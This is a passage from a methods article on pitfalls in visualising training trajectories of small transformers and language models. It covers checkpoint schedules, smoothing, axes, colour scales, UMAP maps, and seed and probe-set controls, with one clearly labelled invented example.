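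### How the save schedule changes the axes

PCA gives every checkpoint the same weight, so a period with many checkpoints has more influence on the axes than a period with few. Carroll and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and added a logarithmic series, for a total of 2,203 checkpoints in 150,000 steps. According to their formula, about 30 per cent of these fall in the first tenth of training, including nearly three quarters of the logarithmic series.

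They repeated the analysis separately on the logarithmically spaced and evenly spaced checkpoints. The logarithmic series gave much the same paths as the full set, but the even series gave noticeably different ones. They suspect that other kinds of variation dominate when time is sampled evenly. The size of the probe set mattered less, and the paths from only 16 sequences already resembled those from 512.

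One remedy is to weight each checkpoint by the number of training steps it represents, counted from halfway to the previous checkpoint to halfway to the next. In Pythia, step 1 would have a weight of 1, step 512 a weight of 372 and step 50,000 a weight of 1,000. These weights aren't neutral either, because they nearly remove the early period in which much of the structure forms. It is safer to draw the plot with and without the weights and rely on what appears in both.

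Honarvar measured how far the directions themselves depend on the schedule. He trained a small transformer on an induction task for 100,000 steps, saved its weights every 100 steps, and recomputed the modes from every second, fifth and tenth checkpoint. The overlap in this table is 1 if two sets of five leading modes span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. The last column counts the modes that carry 90 per cent of the measured effect on the outputs. All figures are averages over five runs:

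| Steps between checkpoints | Overlap with the modes at 100 steps | Modes that carry 90% of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 0.850 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 0.743 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.527 | 2.0 |

The number of important modes stayed small on every schedule, but the modes themselves changed. These results support the claim that a few directions account for most of the change in this model, but not claims about what a particular mode does. In Pythia 70M, the number of important modes also changed, rising from 13 to 21 when Honarvar used 101 checkpoints instead of 51.

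He also tested whether the leading modes matter for learning, which a plot can't show. He restarted training from the same initial weights and blocked all movement along the most important mode. At step 7,000, accuracy on new sequences was 29.8 per cent, against 95.7 per cent in normal training. When he instead blocked a mode with similar movement but less effect on the outputs, accuracy was 89.1 per cent. This is much stronger evidence than a smooth curve on a plot, although the test covers one small task and the modes came from a run that had already finished.

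A high reconstruction score can mislead as much as a picture can. In Pythia 70M, 20 modes reproduced the change in the logits with an R² of 0.967, but the reconstructed model's top token did not match the real model's on any of 128 texts. This can happen because R² averages over all 50,304 logits, while the prediction depends only on the highest.

### Smoothing, time, colour and kinks

Smoothing can make a change seem to start too early. Suppose a score is 0 up to the fifth checkpoint and 1 from the sixth onwards. If each value is averaged with the two on either side, the result is already 0.2 at the fourth checkpoint and doesn't reach 1 until the eighth. The smoothed score rises gradually, starting two checkpoints before the actual jump, which could reverse the apparent order of two onsets. Smoothing also makes neighbouring values more alike, so pure noise can turn into gentle waves.

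The effect of smoothing also depends on the checkpoint schedule. Twenty checkpoints cover 2,000 steps on Carroll and colleagues' even schedule, but about 27,000 steps late in their logarithmic series, from step 100,000 to about step 127,000. Plotting the raw points faintly behind the smoothed line lets readers judge what the smoothing changed.

The time axis can make a steady change look sudden. If a score rises in proportion to the number of steps and reaches 1 at step 100,000, a logarithmic axis shows this:

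| Step | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The four training steps are equally spaced on the page, so the curve looks flat for two thirds of its length and then rises sharply. On a linear axis, a score that gains the same amount with every doubling of the step count seems to jump at the very start instead.

An animation with one frame per checkpoint can also distort the rate of change when the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. The first 11 frames of a Pythia animation cover 512 steps and the next 11 cover about 10,500, so a model that changed at a constant rate would seem to speed up twentyfold. The animator can hold each frame for a time proportional to the steps it covers, or at least print the step number on every frame.

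An attention map can mislead when the program rescales its colours for each frame. If a head has weights of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 at one checkpoint and 0.32, 0.48 and 0.80 at a later one, the two pictures are identical because the proportions are the same. The pattern then seems to have been there from the beginning, although it became 16 times stronger. Using one colour scale for all frames prevents this.

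A kink in a path may have a real cause other than a new mechanism, such as a cut in the learning rate. In some of their runs, Li and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 150, 225 and 275. Such a cut lets the weights settle closer to a minimum, and the path can turn sharply if this takes them in a new direction. Marking each cut on the path lets readers connect it to the kink.

### Maps made with UMAP and t-SNE

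UMAP and t-SNE arrange points on the page so that each one stays close to its nearest neighbours in the original space, rather than projecting them onto fixed directions. This can reveal groups that PCA hides, but the axes have no meaning, and the gaps between groups and the sizes of groups don't reliably reflect distances in the original space. UMAP also tends to spread points evenly over the page even when the original data are dense in some places and sparse in others.

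Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used UMAP to follow a two-layer transformer with 16 attention heads. Each point on their maps is a token in its context, and there is one map for each of four checkpoints. They describe every token by 16 "susceptibilities", one per head. To compute these, they disturb the model's weights many times and calculate

χ = −Cov(change in overall loss due to this head, loss on this token − overall loss)

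Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If χ is negative, disturbances to the head that harm the model in general do extra harm to this prediction, which suggests that the head supports the prediction. A positive χ suggests that the head works against it.

On the final map, the tokens form a long, thin body that Wang and colleagues call the "rainbow serpent", with different kinds of token in different places. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction heads form, the body thickens and tokens that complete a repeated sequence gather along one side. Thickness in a UMAP figure is weak evidence, but the researchers checked it with PCA. Among the tokens that complete a repeated sequence, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent, so the change is in the susceptibilities themselves.

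They also found a "spacing fin", a group of space and newline tokens that follow other such tokens. At step 9,000 it is an island, and later it joins the body. The average susceptibilities of these tokens change with the number of spaces before them, so the model seems to treat them differently. The separation and reattachment are less certain. The island remains when the number of neighbours in the UMAP calculation rises from 45 to 125, but it appeared in only two of four seeds. The fin isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components. The first component accounts for 95 per cent of the variance and each component after the third for less than 0.4 per cent, so UMAP may have made a small difference look as big as a large one.

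Wang and colleagues took more precautions than most. They varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, dismissed any feature that didn't appear every time, and drew an arrow on each map to show the same direction in the data. The four maps still seem to come from separate fits, so a group's position can't be compared between them. They also rescaled each head's values to the same spread before fitting, which would hide any general growth, though it would show in their plot of average susceptibilities over training. One could test whether the fin really detached by measuring the distance from its tokens to their nearest neighbours outside it, in the original 16 dimensions, at every checkpoint.

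### Two models that seem to drift apart

Suppose a researcher adds a component to a small language model and compares its training run with the baseline's. The researcher represents each checkpoint as a vector listing the probability it assigns to the correct next token in each of 200 probe texts, then fits a single PCA to the vectors from both runs and animates the result. Two dots, one for each run, start at the same place and move steadily apart, as if the new component had led the model to a different solution.

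The seed is the first thing to check. A difference in seed wouldn't show at step 0, because an untrained model gives every token a tiny probability whatever its weights are. The control plot shows the distance between the full vectors for three pairs of runs (all numbers in this example are invented):

| Step | Baseline and variant, as animated | Two baselines with different seeds | Baseline and variant with the same seed |
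|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| 20,000 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 0.9 |

The animation compared two runs with different seeds. Two copies of the baseline drift apart just as far as the animated pair, and most of the gap disappears when the seeds match.

In another study, the same animation might have a different cause. Suppose that the seeds match, but the script shuffled the 200 texts before it measured the variant. The 17th number then belongs to one text for the baseline and to another for the variant. Even if the two models are identical, the expected squared distance between their vectors is 2nσ², where n is the number of texts and σ is the standard deviation of the probabilities across texts. With 200 texts, the distance is about

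√(2 · 200) · σ = 20σ

At step 0, all the probabilities are close to zero, so σ is also close to zero and the dots coincide. As the model learns, some texts become easy while others stay hard, and σ grows. When σ reaches 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the distance between the dots reaches 2, 4 and 6, so the animation would show two identical models drifting apart.

Shuffling the probe set doesn't change the average probability, and the two average-probability curves match exactly, which suggests that shuffling caused the difference in the plot. Measuring one baseline checkpoint with both versions of the probe set and plotting the results is the decisive test. The two points should coincide, but here they are 6 units apart.

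If the gap remains after both controls, the researcher still needs to repeat the comparison with other seeds. With four seeds, the plot can show four arrows, each from a baseline's final position to its variant's. If each arrow is 6 units long, their average is also 6 units long when they all point the same way, but only about 3 when they point in unrelated directions. In the second case, the average shrinks further as the researcher adds seeds.
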